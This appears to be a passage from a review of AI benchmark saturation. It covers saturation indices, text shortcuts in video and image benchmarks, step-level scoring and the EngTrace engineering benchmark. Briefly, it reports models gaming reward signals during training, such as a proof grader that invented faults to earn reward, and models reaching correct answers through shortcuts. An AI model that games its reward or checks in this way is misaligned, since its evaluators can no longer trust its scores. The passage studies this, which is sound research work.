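The index does not measure how high the scores are. The definition requires the best score to be near the ceiling, but Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so the leading model is always at it. The index is therefore high wherever the top models tie, whether at 99% or at 60%. LiveBench, a set of regularly refreshed questions, has the highest index in the table, yet its best models score about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this case as stagnation in their discussion, although its index places it in the category of very high saturation. LiveBench also falls just short of Deveci and Ataman's 80% mark, so the two rules classify it differently.

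A stagnant benchmark can start separating models again when a new kind of model arrives. In presenting the study, Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. A saturated benchmark can't recover in this way, because the best models have almost no marks left to gain.

Models may tie at 70% because they all lack some ability that the remaining questions require, in which case a better model will break the tie, or because the true ceiling is not much above 70%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that these two cases are difficult to tell apart from scores alone. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions, so part of the plateau came from the tests rather than the models.

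The highest achievable score may be inherently lower for some kinds of task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to benchmarks for code, maths, question answering and writing. The highly saturated maths benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. All but one of the writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, but most had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that good writing depends partly on the reader's taste, which no model can recover from the prompt. If that is right, better models will not score much higher on these writing benchmarks.

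The evidence fits that explanation but does not establish it. Writing has no answer key, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that their standard error suits accuracy over a fixed set of questions, while scores from judges need a different estimate of uncertainty. Tied writing scores could come from a crude scoring method or from a real limit. The question-answering results are suggestive because they show the pattern within a single type of task. Benchmarks with ambiguous questions, such as Natural Questions and QuAC, were highly saturated well below a perfect score, while high-scoring ones with simpler questions, such as SimpleQA, were less saturated.

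Models also get similar scores well below the maximum on tests of professional work. Stanford HAI reports that models score between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, and that as little as three points separates the top 15 models in each test. Such a ranking is of little help to a law firm choosing a model, even though the models still make many mistakes.

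### Sixty text benchmarks

To find out how common these ties are, Akhtar and colleagues collected 61 technical reports and model descriptions that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks in total. The researchers kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, for a final set of 60. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of them (48%), and at least 0.9 on 14 of those.

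Those 29 include ties at any score, so probably fewer are saturated in the strict sense. The sample leans towards popular benchmarks and excludes tests with images or video. The leaderboards use different prompts and marking, and some omit the newest models.

The researchers then looked for benchmark features associated with a high index. In a statistical model that included all the features, the most consistent predictors were test set size and benchmark age.

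The finding about size follows partly from the formula, which includes the number of questions. If two benchmarks had identical top scores but one had sixteen times as many questions, its R would be twice as large, and an index of 0.78 would become 0.37. Longer tests do separate close models better, as the sample-size calculations in the previous section showed, but the formula made the study's finding almost inevitable.

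Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, although age has no such direct link to the formula. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend is not statistically significant by itself, and Ulurmak and Kurban caution against reading it as a law of ageing. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their models to unchanging tests, although their data cannot show that this is the cause. Popularity seems to add little. More frequently cited benchmarks had higher indices, but after adjustment for age, the correlation was weak (0.22) and not significant.

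Two common safeguards made no detectable difference. The first is to keep the test questions private so that they cannot leak into training data. Private and public benchmarks had similar indices, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support the claim in the study's presentation that private tests have no protective effect. Even if private tests saturated at half the rate of public ones, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four would be highly saturated, which would look much like the public rate.

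The evidence on the second safeguard, asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice, is stronger. The researchers compared 31 open-ended benchmarks with 28 closed ones of similar age and found no meaningful difference. Removing the guessing floor makes each question more informative, as the previous section explained, but evidently not by enough to show up in this comparison. One reason may be that models reach high scores on both formats by learning to do the task. MATH 500, for instance, asks for free-form answers.

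Benchmarks written by crowd workers were more saturated than those written by experts, but they were also older. Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages, and that some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, were still unsaturated after years of use when they collected their scores. They still call age a confounder, because although experts may write harder questions, some or all of the difference could arise because newer benchmarks have had less time to saturate. Expert authorship does not always prevent saturation, since the study also classes MATH 500, which is saturated, as expert-written. Multilingual benchmarks also appeared less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which accounts for most of the difference.

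### Fifty-two benchmarks and an 80% threshold

Deveci and Ataman found a similar proportion using a different method. They listed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used to evaluate their models. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. Unlike the 60-benchmark study, their list includes tests with images, documents and video.

The similarity between 48% and 52% is largely a coincidence, because the two studies count different things. Deveci and Ataman count a benchmark as saturated if a single model reaches 80%, even if every other model is far behind. The scores also come from the developers, who choose which benchmarks to report. Deveci and Ataman observe that the three companies often report different benchmarks, which makes their models hard to compare.

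Most of the 25 benchmarks that no model had passed are recent. Fifteen date from 2025 and eight from 2024, and the other two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, are older tests of video understanding. By the release dates in Deveci and Ataman's list, models had passed only three of the 18 benchmarks from 2025, but 24 of the 34 older ones, or about 70%. Their conclusion that models had already passed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025 is therefore an overstatement.

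Developers also tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers report no MMLU or MATH 500 score for recent models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A missing score may therefore be a sign of saturation, but the same paper warns that a developer may drop a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. Missing scores also affect the saturation index. If the newest models never appear on a leaderboard, its top five still come from an earlier generation, and the index describes models that few people now need to compare.

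Both counts date from 2025, and models have improved since. Stanford HAI reports that the leading models gained 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which had the lowest index of the five in the table. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered GPQA clearly saturated, along with many other text-only reasoning tests in science, maths and coding. Either rule would probably give a higher count for the same benchmarks today.

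Many of the benchmarks that models had passed by 2025 are labelled as tests of reasoning. Deveci and Ataman assign nearly all of their 52 benchmarks to a type of reasoning, such as mathematical, commonsense or multimodal. Most of those that models had passed were in mathematics, general knowledge, commonsense and logic, and reading comprehension. Models were less likely to have passed the programming tests. These labels are broad. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a sentence, counts as commonsense and logical reasoning. TextVQA, which asks questions about the text in photographs, counts as multimodal reasoning, although many of its questions would be perception questions in the sense used here.

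Deveci and Ataman also noticed that a harder benchmark of the same type often brings scores back down. The new questions may be more difficult, or leaked questions may have inflated the scores on the old ones. They argue that evaluators need to measure models' intermediate steps to find out how well they reason. They cannot test that proposal with their own data, which consist of the overall scores that developers published.

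## Why might accuracy reach its ceiling before reasoning scores do?

Scoring the steps of a response can separate models tied on accuracy only if accuracy can reach its ceiling before reasoning scores do. This could happen because models can reach right answers by shortcuts, because strict scoring rules can spread reasoning scores over a wider range, or because developers have largely trained models to get final answers right. The cause matters because a reasoning score picks up failures that accuracy misses if shortcuts are common, whereas a strict scoring rule can spread scores more widely without adding information.

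### Right answers without the right evidence

A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without using the skill the question is supposed to test. One question in EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, asks how someone works with clay and a clay mould. Only one of the five options mentions a clay mould, so a model can answer correctly without watching the video.

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, tested how well a model can answer using only such clues. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model that accepts video directly, the questions and options from six video benchmarks, first with the video and then without it.

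| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without the video | With the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 47.6% | 80.6% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 49.4% | 74.7% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 37.8% | 82.6% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% |

Without the video, the model kept about half of its accuracy on average, but random guessing would have produced much of that. It kept 29% of the points it had scored above chance, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema. Replacing the video with a black screen gave similar results. When Piercy and colleagues instead kept the video and hid the question and options, accuracy fell to about chance, so the clues were in the text.

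Simple rules that involve no AI model, such as choosing the option that shares the most words with the question, can exploit some of the clues. The best of five such rules, picked separately for each benchmark, scored 3 to 10 points above chance. The model without the video scored another 11 points higher on average. General knowledge probably explains part of that gap. For example, one LVBench question asks which floor a well-known Tokyo viewing deck is on. The model may also have seen some of the questions in training, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

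Shortcuts compress the scale as guessing does, but more severely. Suppose that one model follows the video for half of the EgoSchema questions and another for 70%, and that both rely on text clues for the rest, where they are right 48% of the time. They would score 74% and 84%, so the 20-point difference would shrink to about 10 points. If they guessed at random on the rest, the difference would be 16 points.

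These results show how much of a score could come from shortcuts, but the actual amount may be smaller. A model that can answer a question without the video may still use the video when it has one. Piercy and colleagues also tested three agents, systems that search through a video over many steps. They showed each agent the answer options only after it had finished searching. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than when the agent had the options from the start. The options therefore helped mainly with choosing the final answer, and the search had usually gathered enough evidence without them.

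Removing the answer options makes a test harder to exploit, but someone then has to mark free-text answers. Piercy and colleagues used two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, which rated each answer from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option. An answer rated 80 or more counted as correct. On NExT-QA, Gemini's score fell from 86.7% with options to 63.2% with Claude as judge and 54.0% with GPT. On EgoSchema, it fell from 80.6% to 22.6% with Claude and 30.2% with GPT, so neither judge was always stricter. Across all the systems, the judges differed by up to 11.9 points on identical answers.

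The cut-off for counting a free-text answer as correct mattered even more. Averaged over 48 combinations of benchmark, system and judge, multiple-choice scores were 29.1 points higher than free-text scores at the cut-off of 80, 13.0 points higher at 50 and 42.2 points higher at 90. Multiple choice is easier at all three settings, but the size of its advantage depends largely on where the evaluator sets the cut-off. A free-text answer can also lose marks for describing the right event in different words from the option.

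With images, a model can take another kind of shortcut, answering from a rough impression of the scene instead of the detail the question is about. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models, mainly on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The models scored near the ceiling, between 94% and 98%.

Lan and colleagues first deleted 75% of the image tokens, the pieces into which a model divides a picture. Scores for two of the models fell by only about 3 points. But those pieces had already passed through a component that mixes information between them, so the remaining ones may have held some of what was deleted. Blacking out 75% of the picture had a larger effect, reducing scores to between 76% and 81%. With no picture at all, the models scored between 50% and 57%, roughly the same as guessing. The models do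 use the image, but they can answer many of the questions from a small part of it.

The researchers then took pictures where the correct answer was yes and removed only the object in question. After they painted over the object's pixels, the models still answered yes 67% to 94% of the time. Blacking out the whole box around the object reduced this to between 44% and 84%. Some of these answers are reasonable, since a black patch shaped like a baseball glove is fair evidence of a glove. A cleaner test replaced the object with an unrelated one, which made "no" the correct answer. The six models tested still answered yes for 27% to 63% of the pictures.

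Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B score almost the same on the original POPE questions (95% and 94%), but in the replacement test they wrongly answer yes to 27% and 63% of the altered pictures. That 36-point difference would be about six standard errors even if the test used only 117 samples, as a related analysis of altered pictures did. LLaVA is slightly more likely to say yes in general (97% against 93% on unaltered pictures that contain the object), but this is far too small a difference to explain the result. This is good evidence that shortcuts can hide differences near a ceiling. But Lan and colleagues found the difference by changing the pictures and marking the answers as usual, without scoring any reasoning.

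In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) collected 150 diagrams from logic-based IQ tests and annotated by hand the reasoning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, wrote about them. The model answered 41% of the questions correctly. Of those correct answers, 29% had reasoning that misread the diagram, and only 55% had reasoning with no errors.

The 29% rests on about 62 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 41%. It also comes from a model far below the accuracy ceiling. If every question had four options and the model guessed whenever it was stuck, nearly half of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, compared with about 4% for a model with 90% accuracy. Flawed correct answers should therefore become rarer as accuracy rises, unless models have better shortcuts than guessing. The 2026 version of *Do You See Me* reports that models tend to exploit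 multiple-choice formats instead of doing detailed visual analysis.

A small test on mathematics suggests that stronger models still reach some correct answers through flawed reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave four leading models of the time 32 questions that a small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning.

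| Model | Correct answers out of 32 | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 15 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 13 |

The models differ by at most four correct answers but by as many as twelve solutions with sound reasoning. The questions were chosen because they are easy to answer correctly with flawed reasoning, so the rate of flawed solutions would be lower on an ordinary test.

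### All-or-nothing scoring stretches small differences

Suppose one model gets 98% of its steps right and another gets 95%, each problem takes ten steps, and only a flawless solution earns credit. If errors are independent, the first model solves 82% of the problems without a mistake (0.98¹⁰) and the second solves 60% (0.95¹⁰), so a 3-point gap in step accuracy becomes a 22-point gap in flawless solutions.

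The wider gap does little to help tell the models apart, because chance variation has grown too. Under the sample-size formula used earlier for accuracy, an evaluator needs about 59 ten-step problems per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference when marking every step, and about 64 when marking the same problems all-or-nothing. All-or-nothing marking requires slightly more problems because it discards information, treating a solution with one wrong step the same as one with nine. In logits, the gap is 0.95 for single steps and 1.10 for whole problems, so all-or-nothing marking mostly moves the same difference to a part of the scale where it is easier to see.

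If errors on a problem's ten steps are independent, each model's whole-problem score is its step score raised to the tenth power. Either score can then be calculated from the other, so the whole-problem score can't reveal a new ability.

In practice, errors often occur together. A model that misreads a chart in its first step may get all the later steps wrong. If all ten steps always succeeded or failed together, the whole-problem scores would be 98% and 95%, and the gap between them would not widen. If the steps succeeded or failed in pairs, the scores would be 90% and 77%.

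Models can also differ in how their errors are spread across problems, and this can reverse their ranking on the strict score. If the weaker model's errors all fell in the same few problems, it would complete 95% of them overall, while a stronger model with scattered errors would complete 82%. In that case the strict score does add information that the step scores alone can't provide. The difference matters to anyone who needs whole solutions to be right, such as an engineer who can't use a calculation with one bad step. To find it, an evaluator has to compare the strict score with the score that independent errors would produce.

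Video-MME-v2, one of the six video benchmarks above, allows this comparison. Its developers built it because scores on the original Video-MME and similar benchmarks were gradually saturating, according to the Video-MME project page. *Video-MME-v2* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) has four linked questions for each of 800 videos, with eight options per question, and scores each set of four as a group.

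In some groups, the four questions test one skill in different ways. A model that answers N of them correctly scores (N/4)², so three right answers score 56% instead of 75%. In other groups, the questions follow a chain of reasoning, such as working out from a series of clues that a character has faked a death. In these groups, only the correct answers before the first mistake count. According to the project page, this rule is an addition to the squared formula, so a model that gets the first, second and fourth questions right would score 25%.

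Suppose that a model has the same chance p of answering each question correctly and that its answers are independent. The average value of (N/4)² is then

p² + p(1 − p)/4

The last column of this table applies that formula to flat accuracy, which is ordinary accuracy without the grouping.

| | Flat accuracy | Grouped score | Grouped score expected from independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.9 | 90.7 | 91.3 |
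| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 49.4 | 49.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 60.5 | 43.3 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking, 512 frames) | 55.9 | 39.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 37.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0 | 9.7 | 10.3 |

Fu and colleagues interpret the fall from 66.1 to 49.4 as a sign that even the best models often fail to answer related questions consistently. They also divide the grouped score by the flat accuracy and treat the ratio as a measure of robustness, which is 75% for Gemini 3 Pro and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B. But the ratios would be almost the same, 75% and 43%, if the questions in each group of four were unrelated, because the squared formula makes the ratio rise with accuracy.

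The answers may not be independent, despite the close match. The formula ignores the first-mistake rule, which lowers scores, and errors on linked questions probably cluster, which raises scores. The reasoning chains show signs of both effects. Gemini 3 Pro scores 47.0 on them, whereas independent answers at its overall accuracy would score about 30 under the first-mistake rule. Part of the difference arises because the questions get harder along each chain, so mistakes tend to come late.

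Still, the grouped score ranks the leading models in almost the same order as flat accuracy. Among the top seven, only two neighbouring pairs swap places, and the models in each pair are less than a point apart on both scores. Human experts' lead over Gemini 3 Pro grows from 28.8 points to 41.3, but it hardly changes in logits, from 2.26 to 2.30. The formula widens gaps when accuracy is above 50% and shrinks them when it is below.

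Grouping is more useful against shortcuts. Fu and colleagues removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer from the text alone, yet Piercy and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash still scored about twice the chance level without the video. Its flat accuracy without the video was 39% of its accuracy with the video. For the grouped score, the figure was only 20% (10.2 against 51.5), because scattered lucky answers rarely cover every question in a group.

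### Models trained on final answers

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded kinds of response more likely. In mathematics, the reward is usually for a correct final answer, since a program can check it easily. A response that reaches the right answer through unsound steps therefore gets the same reward as one whose steps are sound.

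Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company DeepSeek, report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that this kind of training took models from poor results to saturation within a year on AIME and HMMT, two mathematics competitions marked on final answers. Models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. This is a developer's account of its own models, not a controlled comparison.

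Mang and colleagues trained two copies of the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with identical settings except for the reward. They rewarded one copy for correct final answers and the other for meeting a rubric that listed what a sound solution to each problem should contain. Each copy made up to 1,024 attempts at every problem in AIME 2024. The answer-trained copy found the right answer at least once for 57.9% of the problems, but found it with sound reasoning for only 26.7%. For the rubric-trained copy, the figures were 83.9% and 62.6%.

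The gap between right answers and sound solutions was therefore 31 points after training on answers and 21 after training on rubrics. This fits the idea that rewarding answers lets accuracy get ahead of reasoning. But the comparison does not include the model before training, so the gap may already have existed, and rewarding answers may have failed to close it rather than widened it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and 1,024 attempts give a model far more chances to be lucky than ordinary use would. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the rubrics, scored the examples used to train the reward model, and judged which solutions were sound, although a manual check found no bias towards the rubric-trained copy.

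In the same study, Mang and colleagues suspect that the answer-trained model remembered some answers from its earlier training, in which case rewarding correct answers would reinforce recall as much as reasoning. When they made the model respond without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where its written solution had jumped to the right result without a derivation, and 63% for problems where its solution was flawed in other ways. They acknowledge that this link is only a correlation.

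Results for models that handle images are mixed. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) reports that rewarding outcomes improved reasoning more than perception. Perception improved most where the reward correlated most closely with reading the image correctly. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) counts a question towards a model's visual ability only if the model answers it correctly with the real image and fails with a black one. On this and related measures, ability did not rise steadily from the base model to the version trained with reinforcement learning, even though benchmark scores improved.

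However, *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that perception improved on geometry problems when the reward depended only on correct answers. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) suggests how to reconcile the findings. It rewarded a model for correctness and format on tasks that required looking at the image, and the model became better at finding the right part of the image. In four repeated runs, a control model trained without images gained almost none of this ability. What a model learns from being rewarded for final answers therefore seems to depend on whether the training questions allow shortcuts.

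Developers also choose between candidate versions of a model, but there is less evidence about the effect of this selection. Nwadike and colleagues observed that developers mostly publish answer accuracy. If developers also choose versions by accuracy, this would favour accuracy over sound reasoning, but none of these studies compares models chosen by their answers with models chosen by their reasoning.

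If reasoning scores lag mainly because models are trained on answers, the lag should shrink when developers reward reasoning. Shao and colleagues did this by training a second model to grade proofs and using its grades as the reward. The resulting system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Both competitions require proofs, so proof scores can evidently approach a ceiling too.

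A model rewarded for its reasoning can learn to satisfy the scoring rule without reasoning better. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for giving correct answers, naming the right physical principle and using the right unit. Training improved their choice of principles and units but not their answers.

Shao and colleagues had a similar problem with their grader. They first rewarded it for giving each flawed proof the right mark, which it could do while inventing faults. They then added another model to check whether the faults were real. The average quality of the grader's written analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks were no more accurate than before. However, the checking model that measured this improvement had also supplied part of the grader's reward.

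## Do reasoning scores separate models that tie on accuracy?

Mang and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often their reasoning is sound, but they had picked questions that invite unsound solutions. The fullest test on ordinary questions is *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems on which the best models score between 97% and 99%.

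### A benchmark that records every intermediate value

EngTrace has 150 templates, 30 for each of five branches of engineering. A template is a short program that picks realistic values for a problem, writes the question, and computes the answer and every intermediate quantity. The values can change the method as well as the numbers. For example, some versions of a pumping station problem connect the pumps in series, so that the station stops when any pump fails, and others connect them in parallel, which requires a different calculation. Three experts in the relevant branch had to approve each template, and each expert solved a version by hand before seeing the reference solution. Gull and colleagues also planted four faulty templates in each branch to test the reviewers, and every reviewer rejected all four.

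They generated 15 versions of each template, which makes 2,250 questions, and gave them to 11 models. They then ran several checks on each response, mostly without an LLM judge.

The final-answer check compares each quantity the question asks for with a reference value. A value passes if it is within 0.2% of the reference or within one unit in the last digit shown. A response earns half a mark if only some of its values pass, and nothing if it states no readable answer. Accuracy is the average mark.

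The main reasoning-quality score is milestone coverage. Milestones are values that the reference solution works out and the question does not give. A program searches the response for each one, allowing a 0.5% error and a change of units. For each value the program cannot find, an LLM judge decides whether the response reached it in another form, did not need it, or missed it. Only values that the response reached count toward the score. This is the same kind of score as coverage in the bicycle example.

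The arithmetic check redoes the calculations shown in a response. If a response gives 0.95300 for 0.92979 to the power ⅔, the program calculates 0.95263 and flags the step, even if the final answer is right.

The table shows the five models with the highest accuracy and two weaker ones for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Templates with all 15 versions right | Milestone coverage | Correct answers with an arithmetic flag | Calculations checked per response |
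|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 86.7% | 92.2% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 83.3% | 91.2% | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72.0% | 89.2% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51.3% | 89.2% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31.3% | 81.2% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

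Gull and colleagues conclude that the strongest models barely differ in final-answer accuracy but do differ in their derivations. The claim about accuracy is sound, though final answers carry more information than it implies.

### What the final answers still show

The top five models are within 1.9 points of each other. By the sample-size formula used earlier, an evaluator would need about 910 independent questions per model to reliably detect a gap between 96.9% and 98.8%. EngTrace has more than twice as many questions, but they are not independent, because the 15 versions of each template test much the same procedure. Gull and colleagues therefore compared models template by template, and used a stricter threshold for significance because they were testing 55 pairs of models. Three of the ten pairs in the top five differ significantly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.4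 mini, and Claude Sonnet 5 also beats GPT-5.4 mini.

At least one of those three differences has little to do with engineering. GLM-5.3-Flash gave no readable answer to 2.0% of the questions, compared with 0.4% for DeepSeek. On the questions each model answered, both scored about 99.2%. The top five lost 231 marks in total, 71 of them to missing answers. They lost another 38 on answers that were within 0.2% of the reference but did not have the exact digits the question required. The larger GLM-5.3 returned 99 empty responses because it ran out of space, and it would move from seventh place to first if only readable answers counted.

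Settings matter even more. GPT-5.4 mini scored 85.2% by default and 96.9% with its reasoning mode on, a gain about six times the gap between first and fifth place. The larger GPT-5.4, also with reasoning on, scored 99.7% on a subset of 450 questions, less than two marks short of a perfect score.

The 11 models differ much more in the share of templates they solve on all 15 versions, which ranges from 31% to 90%, than in accuracy. Gull and colleagues describe this as a difference in reliability, since no model fails every version of more than five templates. The measure applies all-or-nothing scoring to final answers. The gap between gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek is 18 percentage points in accuracy and 59 in fully solved templates, but 3.0 logits on both measures.

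The strict score may separate one pair of models that tie on accuracy. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and GPT-5.4 mini are 0.02 points apart on accuracy, but Muse Glimmer fully solves 121 templates and GPT-5.4 mini solves 108. Muse Glimmer's mistakes are concentrated in fewer templates, so an engineer could more easily learn which problems to keep away from it. The 13-template gap is suggestive at best, because it is only about 1.8 standard errors if the two results are treated as separate samples. The strict score uses only final answers, so no one had to score the reasoning steps.

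### Milestone coverage separates fewer models

The top five models score between 89.2% and 92.2% on milestone coverage, a spread of 3.0 points, which is slightly wider than the 1.9 points for accuracy. In logits, however, coverage has the smaller spread, roughly 0.36 against 0.97 for accuracy, because its scores are further from the ceiling.

Coverage is also noisier than accuracy here. Its 95% intervals for the top five models are 4 to 5 points wide, compared with 1 to 3.5 points for accuracy. Only one of the ten pairs, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, differs significantly on coverage, and accuracy already separated those two.

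The pattern is the same across all 11 models. Accuracy separates 36 of the 55 pairs, while coverage separates 15, all of which accuracy also separates. Coverage even misses some large differences in accuracy. Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.4 mini both have 89.2% coverage, although their accuracy differs by 7 percentage points.

The result also depends on how one counts a milestone. Gull and colleagues tried four versions of the score, and the groupings they report for each show how many pairs differ.

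| Score | Range among the top five | Pairs that differ, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for comparison | 96.9–98.8% | 3 |
| Coverage as published | 89.2–92.2% | 1 |
| Coverage counting only values the program finds | 84.7–90.3% | 5 |
| Coverage without the final answer's own values | 81.7–85.9% | 2 |
| Coverage without values the judge considers unnecessary | 96.6–98.4% | 0 |

The best evidence for their conclusion comes from the version without the judge, which separates five of the ten pairs, including Claude Sonnet 5 (90.3%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (86.1%), which are tied on accuracy. But all five differences disappear when responses no longer lose marks for values that their own methods did not need, and the scores are then as close to the ceiling as accuracy is. This last version is probably too lenient. In a trial with 88 falsified values, the judge excused 22 as unnecessary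 when it should have marked them missing. Even so, the comparison suggests that the version without the judge was largely measuring how closely models follow the reference solution.

For example, one question gives a formula for the velocity of a fluid and asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at the point (1.3, 1.1). The reference solution calculates two derivatives at that point, 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts the second from the first to get 3.9. One response did the algebra first, found that the vorticity is 3x everywhere, and substituted 1.3 to get 3.9. Its answer and method are correct, and the method is arguably neater, but its coverage is only one out of three because it never states 2.6 or −1.3.

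Coverage can also be perfect when a solution states a rule incorrectly. In another test, Gull and colleagues took a correct solution about water flowing through a channel and changed one sentence to invert the formula for hydraulic radius, which is the area of the flow divided by the length of channel wall it touches. They left the numbers alone, so the step still divided 6.48 by 7.5 and got 0.864. Every value matched, and the arithmetic and final answer were correct. They planted 60 errors of this kind, and their programs caught none.

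For these reasons, they write that coverage ranks how much of the expected route a model shows, "not how soundly it reasons". A third experiment supports this. Adding the governing equations to the questions led Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini to state more of the milestones, but changed their accuracy by less than 5 points. The equations seem to have affected how the models set out their work more than whether they could answer the questions correctly.

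Coverage is more useful for studying wrong answers. The four least accurate models still state 46% to 59% of the milestones when they get a question wrong, whereas at most 17.5% would match by chance. Much of their method was therefore sound. Models near the accuracy ceiling give few wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 20 readable wrong answers to questions with milestones, and 11 of them contained every milestone, so it tended to go wrong at the very end or in the form of the answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave 12, and only one contained every milestone. This may be a real difference in how the two models fail, but it rests on 32 responses out of about 4,500.

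### Wrong arithmetic behind right answers

The arithmetic flags separate the top models much more clearly. Claude Sonnet 5 makes at least one faulty calculation in 14.3% of its correct answers (interval 11.1% to 17.7%), compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (0.3% to 1.0%). An expert checked 189 flags from across the models and confirmed that 171 were real errors.

Flag rates vary partly because some models show more arithmetic than others, which gives them more chances to make a slip. A rough adjustment is to estimate the error rate per calculation that would produce each model's flag rate if slips were independent. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-235B have flag rates of 7.5%, 14.3% and 23.2%, but their estimated error rates per calculation are about 2.3%, 2.9% and 2.6%. Qwen's flag rate is highest mainly because it writes out about ten calculations per response.

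The adjustment does not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash still have rates of 0.2% to 0.4% per calculation, roughly a tenth of the rate for the other three. So Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek do seem to really differ, despite their nearly identical accuracy.

How much that difference matters is less clear. Writing 0.95300 instead of 0.95263 is an error of 0.04%, and an answer calculated from it could easily stay within the 0.2% tolerance. Many slips in responses with correct answers may be this small. The check also covers only the response that the user sees, while most of these models first work through the problem in separate text. A model may therefore have calculated a result correctly and made the slip only when writing it up. These slips would still matter to someone who reuses the intermediate figures.

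The check also misses many faulty steps. Gull and colleagues added an LLM judge to review the steps that the program did not flag, and together the two checks found only 36% of the faulty steps that experts had marked in correct answers. The judge flagged steps in 5.4% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers and 11.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's, whereas the arithmetic check had the higher flag rate for Claude Sonnet 5. Gull and colleagues therefore use the flag rates to decide which responses to read and do not rank models by them.

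### How often right answers had unsound reasoning

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from the study Gull and colleagues ran to validate their checks. Fifteen experts labelled 300 responses from five other models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They judged each step, each milestone, the final answer, and whether the reasoning was sound overall. Whether the final answer was correct predicted the verdict on overall soundness almost perfectly, scoring 0.974 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

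The experts found 178 incorrect steps behind correct answers, but 175 of them were calculation errors. Only three involved anything else, such as a wrong principle. If that holds for the top five models in the main test, their correct answers contain very little unsound reasoning for any score to detect.

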